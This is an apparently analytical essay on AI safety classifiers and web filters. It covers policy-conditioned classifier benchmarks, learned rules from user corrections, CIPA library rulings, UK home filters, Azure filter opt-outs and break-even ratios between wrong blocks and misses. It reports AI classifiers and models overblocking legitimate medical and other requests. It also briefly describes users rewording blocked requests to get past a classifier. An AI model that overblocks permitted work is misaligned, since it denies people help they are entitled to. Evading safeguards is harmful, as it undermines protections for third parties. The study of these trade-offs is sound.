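Training a model on one policy can make it worse at following others. After ordinary supervised training on the strictest policy, Qwen2.5-VL's score on that policy rose from 70 to 84, but its overblock rate under the loosest policy rose from 53 to 59 percent. When trained on the loosest policy instead, it allowed everything under all five policies. A developer who retrains a classifier for one customer therefore shouldn't assume it will suit another.

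Bai and colleagues reported overblocking and misses separately. They gave models 2,000 examples in four equal groups, which differed in whether the usual rules treat the content as harmful and whether the policy supplied with it had a rule against it. They compared SingGuard, their own classifier, with Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model.

| Usual verdict | Does the supplied policy prohibit it? | Type of error | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard, slow mode |
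|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Overblocking | 5.6% | 8.4% |
| Harmful | No | Overblocking | 26.2% | 27.8% |
| Harmful | Yes | Miss | 47.6% | 24.2% |
| Harmless | Yes | Miss | 62.0% | 43.0% |

SingGuard's overblock rate rose from 8 to 28 percent when the policy allowed something that the usual rules prohibit. Its miss rate rose from 24 to 43 percent when the policy prohibited something that the usual rules allow.

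SingGuard was more accurate overall than Qwen3-VL-8B (74 percent versus 65 percent), but only because it missed less of what it should have blocked. It overblocked slightly more in both groups where overblocking was possible. This evidence suggests that SingGuard's special training would help a school that wants to add a restriction, but not a hospital that wants to remove one.

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested policies closer to those that real products might use. One policy allows nudity in medical and educational images, while another, for families, blocks it everywhere. The study used 265 images, each tested under an average of seven or eight combinations of policies. Besides F1, it used a score that credits a model only if it blocks an image under the policy that prohibits it and allows the same image under the policy that permits it.

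| Model | F1 | Score on matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58 | 46 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71 | 51 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 77 | 72 |

GuardReasoner scored higher than GPT-5.4 on F1 but almost never changed its verdict correctly when the policy changed. A company that chose a classifier by F1 alone could end up with one that ignores the company's policy.

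PolicyShiftGuard, trained on pairs of this kind, did best on both scores. But its accuracy fell from 86 percent on the kinds of policy it had trained on to 70 percent on new ones. Gemini's accuracy rose from 70 to 78 percent between the same two sets, so the new policies weren't harder in general. PolicyShiftGuard still did better than Gemini on the matched pairs and was more than 30 times as fast. People got 89 percent of the verdicts right, so there is room for improvement. Song and colleagues did not report overblocking and misses separately.

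Longer reasoning helps some models. In the SafePyramid test, GPT-5.5 did much better on the made-up concepts at its highest reasoning effort than at its lowest, but hardly any better on the separate rules. SingGuard's slow mode was only two percentage points more accurate than its fast mode under changed policies, and it took about 7.3 seconds per example instead of 0.4. Song and colleagues found that their small models did worse when trained to reason first than when trained to give a verdict directly.

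### Learning rules from reported mistakes

An operator can't foresee every case when it writes a policy. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to fill the gaps with corrections from users. The system is meant for AI agents that handle private data and use other software. At the end of each day, a larger model turns the reported mistakes into written rules. The classifier itself stays the same but receives the relevant rules with later requests.

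One such rule was that people in confidential jobs may still share public information. A broad rule like this can cover many new cases, which a whitelist of exact texts can't. If similar cases have different right answers, the rule is too broad and the system writes narrower ones, for example to separate routine sharing between colleagues from sharing a client's insurance details.

The system uses a broad rule only after enough evidence has built up for it. If $s$ later or earlier cases support the rule and $c$ contradict it, then:

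$$\text{confidence} = \text{a low percentile of } \mathrm{Beta}(1+s,\ 1+c)$$

The Beta distribution describes how often the rule is likely to be right, given the evidence. At the 10th percentile, a rule with one supporting case and no contradictions has a confidence of 0.32, and a rule with ten has 0.81. The first rule scores lower because a single correct result could easily be a fluke. The operator can require more confidence for rules that allow things than for rules that refuse them.

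Kim and colleagues simulated several days of use with three existing sets of test cases on privacy and harmful tasks. The classifier scored 82 without learned rules and 96 with LiSA, on a scale from 0 to 100 that weights allowing and refusing equally. When the researchers made 20 percent of the reports wrong, LiSA still scored 92. Without the confidence requirement, it scored 85, because rules based on wrong reports affected many later decisions. The paper's scores don't separate overblocking from misses.

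The simulation gave the classifier better feedback than it would get in real use. The classifier received a correction for every mistake, including each time it allowed something harmful, and the wrong reports were random. Real feedback would be much more one-sided. A nurse whose note is blocked has a reason to complain, but someone who gets the dangerous answer he wanted does not. Even if every report were honest, most would be about overblocking, and the system's rules would probably become too lax. Requiring more confidence for permissive rules would slow this down. An operator would also need staff to review a sample of the requests that the classifier allowed, since nobody else is likely to report the harmful ones.

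### When context reveals a danger

In most of the examples so far, context shows that an alarming request is harmless, but it can also show that an ordinary answer is dangerous for the person who receives it. Advice to fast or lift heavy weights may be fine for a healthy adult but not for someone with an eating disorder or a recent operation.

In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) looked for this in real conversations. They paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to share their histories, which included 15,555 conversations about health. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the safety of ChatGPT's answers, first without the user's history and then with a profile of what the user had revealed in earlier conversations, such as illnesses and medicines. The comparison covers the 5,657 conversations that had a profile.

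| Country | Conversations | High-risk without history | High-risk with history |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,834 | 29.3% | 44.4% |
| Brazil | 2,772 | 26.1% | 42.7% |
| Nigeria | 566 | 38.3% | 51.8% |
| Pakistan | 485 | 36.5% | 51.1% |

About a quarter of the conversations that looked low-risk on their own became high-risk once Gemini had the history. Only 6 to 10 percent of the high-risk ones became low-risk. In India, about 180 of every 1,000 conversations moved into the high-risk group and about 30 moved out.

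Adding the history made the most difference for conversations about fitness and lifestyle. Depending on the country, 28 to 38 percent of them were high-risk without the history, and 55 to 68 percent were high-risk with it. A safety classifier that looks for alarming words would be unlikely to flag a question about an exercise plan.

The size of the effect is uncertain. In the second round, Gemini judged whether an answer was safe for this particular user, and a list of someone's illnesses may make almost any advice look riskier. Giving Gemini a different user's profile would have helped check this. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella read a sample of the conversations rated high-risk without history and found a concrete problem in each, but that doesn't confirm the ratings that used history. No clinician scored the answers, and the study did not measure whether anyone came to harm. The users with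 profiles also had riskier conversations to begin with.

Still, the basic finding is plausible, and it points to a limit of per-context policies. A developer writing a policy for a fitness app knows that its users want exercise plans, but not that a particular user has an ulcer. The app would need the user's history to account for the ulcer, so it would have to store sensitive health information that could leak or be misused. Blocking would also often be the wrong response, because someone with an ulcer who asks about fasting needs a warning or advice to see a doctor.

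### Who writes the policy, and who checks it

The operator usually knows most about its users, so it is the natural choice to write the policy, but some operators will write bad ones. A company that runs a companion chatbot loses customers when it blocks them, but it may lose little when a user is harmed. If it applies the decision rule counting only its own losses, it will tend to block too little. Schools often have an incentive to block too much, as they do with web filters, because a harmful answer could end up in the news and a blocked homework question won't.

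The AI developer can limit how lax a deployment's policy gets by applying some rules everywhere. Anthropic does this with its biology classifier, which it loosens only for organisations it has vetted. The case for a fixed rule is strongest when the harm would fall on people outside the deployment. A hospital can reasonably set the rules on toxic doses because it is responsible for its own patients, but it has no similar right to decide how much pandemic risk everyone else should accept.

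A minimum set of rules doesn't prevent policies from being too broad, but publishing the policies would help. Web filter vendors treat their lists of sites as proprietary, but a parent or pupil could read a page of written rules and object to one of them. American schools could hold a public hearing on a policy for an AI tutor, as they do for their internet safety policies.

A review of the policy should include a test, because classifiers often apply policies incorrectly. Somebody other than the policy's author should collect real requests from the deployment and run them through the classifier. If it allows all of 300 legitimate requests, it probably blocks less than 1 percent of requests like those. The test also needs prohibited requests, or a policy that blocked nothing would pass. The operator should repeat the test after each change to the policy or the classifier, since a new exception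 can affect how the classifier applies the old rules.

Bai and colleagues warn that unclear or conflicting rules can lead to inconsistent verdicts. A rule against "inappropriate medical content" gives a classifier little more information than a category label, so a school that relied on it could block the same pages on contraception that its web filter blocked. A rule against giving pupils instructions for self-harm is much easier to apply and test.

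The product can also show users which rule caused a block, so they would know whether to question the rule or how the classifier applied it. The classifier will sometimes identify the wrong rule, so a staff member still has to read the appeals.

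## Turning the filter off, and the three remedies compared

A hospital that can't get a classifier to follow its policy might prefer to turn it off. Doing so ends the correct blocks along with the wrong ones. American libraries and British households have been able to turn off their web filters for years, under different rules about who can do it.

### Asking a librarian

The Children's Internet Protection Act, as published on govinfo, lets staff at libraries that receive E-Rate discounts disable the filter "during use by an adult" for "bona fide research or other lawful purpose". Libraries with grants under a different federal programme may disable it for anyone, including a child.

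The exception helped save the Act. The Pennsylvania judges who struck down the library provisions in 2002 thought it was inadequate because some people would be too embarrassed to ask for the filter to be turned off. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling by six votes to three in *United States v. American Library Association* (2003). Chief Justice William Rehnquist, writing for four justices, reasoned that libraries have always chosen what to stock and that leaving out online pornography is the same kind of choice. He thought the ease of disabling the filter answered any concern about overblocking, and that nobody has a constitutional right to avoid embarrassment at a library. The government's lawyer had assured the Court that patrons would not have to explain their requests.

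Rehnquist needed at least one more vote. Justices Anthony Kennedy and Stephen Breyer agreed with the result, and both relied heavily on adults being able to ask for the filter to be turned off. Kennedy saw little to object to if librarians disabled it "without significant delay", but said that patrons could bring a new case against a library that didn't. Breyer compared the request to an interlibrary loan, for which readers also have to ask and wait.

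Justice John Paul Stevens objected that patrons don't know what a filter blocks, so they can't tell whether it is worth asking staff to turn it off. He compared the filter to a library that keeps many of its books in unmarked, locked rooms. Justice David Souter pointed out that under the Act staff "may" disable the filter but don't have to, and that the FCC had left the decision to local communities. He wrote that he would not have dissented on this issue if adults could get an unfiltered computer simply by asking, so he disagreed with Kennedy and Breyer largely about what librarians would do in practice.

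### What libraries did

Some libraries refused to turn the filter off. Phoenix barred its librarians from removing filters at an adult's request. In *Please Disable the Entire Filter*, Anten considered this policy at odds with the 2003 decision. The Washington State library district whose filter Haselton tested also refused, and would unblock a single page or site only if staff thought it suitable for all patrons, including children.

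U.S. District Judge Edward Shea of the Eastern District of Washington upheld that policy in April 2012, in *Bradburn et al v. North Central Regional Library District*. He noted that the district's 28 libraries were fairly small and that only one had a partition around the children's area, so children could see an adult's unfiltered screen. He also thought the district probably couldn't offer internet access at all without the federal money.

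Shea's legal reasoning is open to doubt. He asked only whether the policy was reasonable, partly because a majority of the Supreme Court had rejected one argument for a stricter test. But Breyer, who was in that majority, had written that a reasonableness test was too weak for this law. Shea also didn't address Kennedy's condition about delay, although the patrons had complained of slow answers to their requests.

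The ACLU of Washington noted that many other libraries don't filter at all, and that many of those that do will disable the filter on request or let the patron do it with a mouse click. But the American Library Association, which was the lead challenger in the 2003 case, says in *Internet Filtering*, a policy statement amended in 2025, that filters often aren't disabled in practice, because some staff are unsure what the law protects for adults and sometimes an administrator outside the library controls the filter. Neither organisation gives a count, so it is hard to know how often an adult who asks gets an unfiltered computer.

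Where disabling the filter is an option, it has two advantages over unblocking one site at a time. A patron who asks staff to unblock a page on herpes reveals what she wants to read, but asking them to turn off the whole filter reveals much less. She also doesn't need to know which pages the filter is hiding to ask for it to be turned off, which answers part of Stevens's objection.

### Opting out in Britain

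British home filters differ from library filters because the account holder can switch them off without asking anyone. Open Rights Group combined uptake figures from late 2015 with later customer numbers to estimate how many households used the home filters.

| Provider | Share of customers using the filter | Households |
|---|---|---|
| BT | 6% | 550,000 |
| Sky | 30–40% | 2 million |
| TalkTalk | 14% | 450,000 |
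| Virgin Media | 12.4% | 650,000 |

TalkTalk confirmed its number, and the rest are rough estimates. The total is about 3.7 million households, more than half of them with Sky. Sky had switched the filter on for customers who made no choice, so many of its filtered households probably never chose it. Open Rights Group warned that such defaults extend filtering to homes with no children.

Mobile networks make opting out harder. Several switch the filter on by default, and customers generally have to prove they are over 18 to remove it. Some networks ask for a document such as a passport. An adult who only wants to look up a pub may decide that proving their age isn't worth the trouble.

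The right to opt out also does little for the owner of a blocked site. One website owner rang Virgin Media to report a mistake, and an adviser suggested she tell all her customers to disable their filters. Most people who see a block notice will go to another site, and some will assume the first one contained something unpleasant.

A home filter covers the whole household, so a parent who turns it off to read about wine also turns it off for the children, and it stays off until someone remembers to turn it back on. Some providers offer a timer that can, for example, turn the filter off late in the evening. A librarian can turn the filter off for one adult at one computer, which leaves fewer people who might need the filter without it.

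### Switching off an AI classifier

Whether a developer can turn off an AI safety classifier depends on who runs the model. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), the report of a conference on open AI models, says that most closed models that developers reach through a company's interface have built-in safeguards such as content filters. Developers who download an open model and run it on their own computers can decide whether to use a classifier.

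Customers of Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service can adjust its filter's thresholds, but they need Microsoft's approval to turn off blocking. They can apply through a form for "modified content filtering", and those approved get two more options. "No filters" allows content of any severity. "Annotate only" also blocks nothing, but the classifier still rates the text and sends its ratings to the customer's software.

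The second option seems to suit a medical tool that has to detect signs of self-harm. The tool could alert a clinician when the rating is high and let the conversation continue. Elhanafy, whose tool kept stopping partway, asked on Microsoft's forum how to handle or disable the filter. The accepted answer was that nobody can fully disable it in the service he was using to build his agent. That seems to conflict with the approval route, since he was using an OpenAI model. The agent service may have had a stricter rule, or the person who answered may have been wrong. A hospital should check with Microsoft before it designs a product around an unfiltered model.

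Anthropic and OpenAI offer approved scientists looser biology safeguards without turning off every safeguard. A clinic that switches off Microsoft's filter can read about injuries and overdoses without interruption, but turning the filter off doesn't give it the help with virus design that Anthropic restricts.

Switching off the classifier also leaves other safeguards in place. The main model still refuses what its developer trained it to refuse. Models differ widely in how much they refuse, so a hospital could disable the classifier and still get mostly refusals. Microsoft's terms still apply, and Microsoft separately monitors its OpenAI service for signs of violations. This monitoring can lead to action against a customer, but it may not stop a harmful answer from reaching the user.

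When an organisation runs an open model itself, no AI company monitors its requests unless the organisation arranges it. François and colleagues see this control as an advantage, because developers who manage their own safety tools face less risk from unexpected model updates. Those developers must also choose and maintain the tools and detect misuse themselves. A large hospital may have the staff to do that, but a two-doctor practice probably won't.

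A classifier can also be off unintentionally. If Microsoft's filter fails or takes too long, the request goes through unfiltered, with an error message that the customer's software can detect. That suits a hospital, where a delay may be worse than an unfiltered answer. A school's tutoring software should probably hold back the answer until the filter is working again.

### The remedies on the same numbers

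The error rates from the 2002 filter study allow a direct comparison of the remedies, but they describe web pages and only illustrate how an AI classifier might perform. At the strictest setting, the filters blocked 24 percent of health sites and missed 9 percent of pornographic ones. At the loosest, they blocked 1.4 percent and missed 13 percent.

Suppose that a clinic's staff send 10,000 requests, of which 10 are prohibited, and that users of a public site send another 10,000, of which 1,000 are prohibited. The whitelist and the per-context policy need some further assumptions:

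- The whitelist covers half of the legitimate requests and none of the prohibited ones. The filter would have blocked the same share of requests in both halves.
- The per-context policy is written for the clinic and starts from the loosest setting. It prevents four out of five of the remaining wrong blocks, but lowers the catch rate from 87 to 82 percent. These numbers are invented.
- Turning the filter off removes all of its blocks. The table leaves out refusals by the main model.

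| Option | Clinic: wrong blocks | Clinic: misses | Public site: wrong blocks | Public site: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest setting | 2,398 | 0.9 | 2,160 | 90 |
| Strictest, with whitelist | 1,199 | 0.9 | 1,080 | 90 |
| Loosest setting | 140 | 1.3 | 126 | 130 |
| Loosest, with whitelist | 70 | 1.3 | 63 | 130 |
| Per-context policy | 28 | 1.8 | 25 | 180 |
| Filter off | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1,000 |

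Loosening the setting helps the clinic's staff much more than whitelisting does. A whitelist that covers half of all legitimate requests still leaves 1,199 wrong blocks at the strictest setting, while the loosest setting without a whitelist leaves 140. The loosest setting misses more of the requests it should block, but by less than half a request in 10,000.

To choose between two options, the clinic has to decide how much worse a miss is than a wrong block. If the stricter option has overblock rate $f_1$ and catch rate $c_1$, the looser one has $f_2$ and $c_2$, and $b$ is the base rate, they do equal harm when a miss is this many times as bad as a wrong block:

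$$\text{break-even ratio} = \frac{f_1 - f_2}{c_1 - c_2} \times \frac{1-b}{b}$$

Above that ratio the stricter option is better, and below it the looser one is. With the filter off, both rates are zero.

| Stricter option | Looser option | Break-even, clinic | Break-even, public site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest setting | Loosest setting | 5,644 | 51 |
| Strictest setting | Filter off | 263 | 2.4 |
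| Loosest setting | Per-context policy | 224 | 2.0 |
| Loosest, with whitelist | Per-context policy | 84 | 0.76 |
| Loosest setting | Filter off | 16 | 0.14 |
| Per-context policy | Filter off | 3.4 | 0.03 |

Suppose each wrong block wastes five minutes of a nurse's time. The strictest setting is better for the clinic than the loosest only if a miss does at least as much harm as wasting about 470 hours of nurses' time. Turning the filter off is better than the loosest setting only if a miss does less harm than wasting 80 minutes. The clinic could reasonably turn the filter off if the prohibited requests come from bored staff looking for pornography, but it should keep the filter on if they come from someone planning to poison a patient.

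Prohibited requests are 100 times as common on the public site as in the clinic, and every break-even ratio is 111 times lower. Turning the filter off on the public site makes sense only if a miss does less harm than wasting about 43 seconds of somebody's time. The clinic's policy also suits the public site badly, because it beats the loosest setting there only if a miss is less than twice as bad as a wrong block. In the clinic, that limit is 224 times as bad.

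### How far to trust the ratios

The ratio of 5,644 is less precise than it looks because it depends on a gap of four percentage points between two rounded catch rates. A real gap of three to five points would put the ratio between about 4,500 and 7,500. Even the lower figure is a very demanding test for the strictest setting.

The subject of the requests matters more. At the loosest setting, the filters blocked about 10 percent of the sites found by searching for "safe sex". At that rate, a sexual health clinic's filter would wrongly block 999 of its 9,990 legitimate requests. Turning the filter off would be better than using the loosest setting unless a miss were more than about 115 times as bad as a wrong block. A policy that allowed most of the wrongly blocked requests and still blocked the prohibited ones would be better than either.

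A real policy might not work that well, because classifiers often keep blocking things that a policy allows. If the clinic's policy prevented only one in five of the wrong blocks and lowered the catch rate by the same amount, it would beat the loosest setting only when a miss was less than 56 times as bad as a wrong block. A clinic should measure both rates on its own requests before it relies on the policy.

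The whitelist adds no misses in the table because the table assumes that no approved user misuses it. If one of the clinic's ten prohibited requests came from an approved user, the loosest setting with the whitelist would miss 2.2 requests instead of 1.3. Adding the whitelist would then be worthwhile only if a miss were less than about 80 times as bad as a wrong block. The whitelist may therefore be acceptable for questions about overdoses, but it is far too weak a safeguard for questions about making a virus more dangerous.

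The main model's own refusals strengthen the case for turning the classifier off. Suppose the model would refuse half of the prohibited requests whether or not the classifier caught them. Turning off the clinic's filter would then allow 5 harmful answers instead of 10, and would be better than the loosest setting as long as a miss was less than about 32 times as bad as a wrong block. If the model refuses nearly everything the classifier blocks, the classifier adds very little protection.

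### Fixed pages and new requests

The first limit of the comparison with web filters is what the software has to judge. The judges in the 2002 library case concluded that any reasonably effective filter would wrongly block a substantial number of pages. In their opinion, published by Project Gutenberg as *Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA) Ruling*, they also found that no technology then conceivable could decide whether a picture met the legal definitions. Part of the difficulty was how quickly the web grew and changed.

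An AI classifier avoids that problem because it reads each request as it arrives. A more accurate classifier can reduce both overblocking and misses. AI classifiers' error rates won't necessarily match those from 2002 and could be better or worse. For example, Claude Fable 5's original safeguards blocked a much larger share of medical licensing questions than the share of health sites that web filters blocked at their loosest setting.

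The base rate still has the same effect on AI safety classifiers, because the effect follows from counting requests and applies to any classifier with a given pair of error rates. Context is still important too, because the wording of the paracetamol question doesn't show whether a nurse asked it, however accurately a classifier interprets the words.

Stevens's objection about hidden material applies less to AI. A library patron may not know what was on a blocked page, but someone whose question is blocked knows what she asked and can judge whether to appeal. She loses this advantage if a product sends her question to a weaker model without telling her.

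### Harms worse than pornography

A child who sees a pornographic picture may be upset, but a successful biological attack could kill a great many people. No school filter has to prevent anything comparable, so we can't use the 2002 study to decide how strict an AI company should be about pathogens.

The break-even ratios still apply if the company uses the average harm from a miss. Suppose that one in 10,000 missed requests leads to a disaster ten million times as bad as a wrong block, and that the others do no harm. On average, a miss is then 1,000 times as bad as a wrong block. The total harm in the clinic, counted in wrong blocks, would be as follows:

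| Option | Harm from wrong blocks | Average harm from misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest setting | 2,398 | 900 | 3,298 |
| Loosest setting | 140 | 1,300 | 1,440 |
| Per-context policy | 28 | 1,800 | 1,828 |
| Filter off | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

In this example, the loosest setting does best and turning the filter off does by far the worst. If the disaster were ten times as bad, the strictest setting would do best, with a lower total (11,398) than the loosest (13,140). Anthropic's argument for a safety margin in biology depends on harms of that size. The argument for switching off a filter in a clinic holds for ordinary medical subjects, where a miss usually does limited harm, but not for help with weapons.

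The strictest setting also looks inadequate when the possible harm is very large, because it still misses 9 percent of prohibited requests. A company that feared a disaster from a single answer would need other protections, such as monitoring accounts or not giving the model the dangerous ability.

### Users who try again

The filters in the 2002 study judged each page once, but a person who wants a harmful answer from an AI model can reword the request after each block. If he makes five attempts and the classifier's chance of catching each one is independent, the loosest setting would let him through at least once about 50 percent of the time, and the strictest about 38 percent. Real attempts aren't independent, and a skilled attacker learns from each block, so the true rates could be considerably higher or lower.

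If all ten of the clinic's prohibited requests came from people this persistent, and legitimate users never tried again, the strictest setting would beat the loosest once a miss was about 1,800 times as bad as a wrong block, rather than 5,644 times. Turning the filter off would beat the loosest setting until a miss was 28 times as bad, rather than 16, because the filter would stop fewer people. The clinic would still have good reason to avoid the strictest setting for most medical subjects.

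Determined pupils have found plenty of ways around web filters too, but an AI company can improve its odds by looking for repeated attempts from one account. A hospital that disables its classifier could keep this protection by using Microsoft's "Annotate only" option and having someone review accounts with many high ratings. That would probably catch persistent misuse better than a single harmful question.

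Legitimate users adapt as well. A doctor whose note gets blocked may take out the word "suicidal" and try again. The log will record one wrong block and one success, but the model's summary will lack a fact that the next doctor needs. Block counts therefore understate the harm of overblocking when users learn to leave things out.

### When a block is only a fallback

A fallback usually harms a legitimate user less than a web filter's block notice does. If a needless fallback did a tenth as much harm as a wrong block, the strictest setting's 2,398 fallbacks in the clinic would do as much harm as about 240 wrong blocks, which is still more than the loosest setting's 140. The strictest setting would harm legitimate users less only if a fallback did less than about 6 percent as much harm as a block.

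That may be realistic for a student's question. For a protein designer who needs the stronger model, a fallback does about as much harm as a block, and the break-even ratios stay roughly the same.

The weaker model may also give a harmful user some of what he wanted. If $k$ is the harm of a needless fallback as a share of the harm of a wrong block, and $h$ is the share of the harm from a miss that the fallback prevents, then, if both settings use the fallback:

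$$\text{break-even ratio with a fallback} = \text{original ratio} \times \frac{k}{h}$$

If $k$ is a tenth and $h$ is a half, the strictest setting beats the loosest in the clinic once a miss is about 1,130 times as bad as a wrong block. Without a fallback, a miss would have to be 5,644 times as bad. A fallback can therefore justify a much stricter classifier, provided that the weaker model lacks the dangerous ability. This doesn't apply to the paracetamol question, where $h$ is close to zero because almost any model can give the lethal dose.
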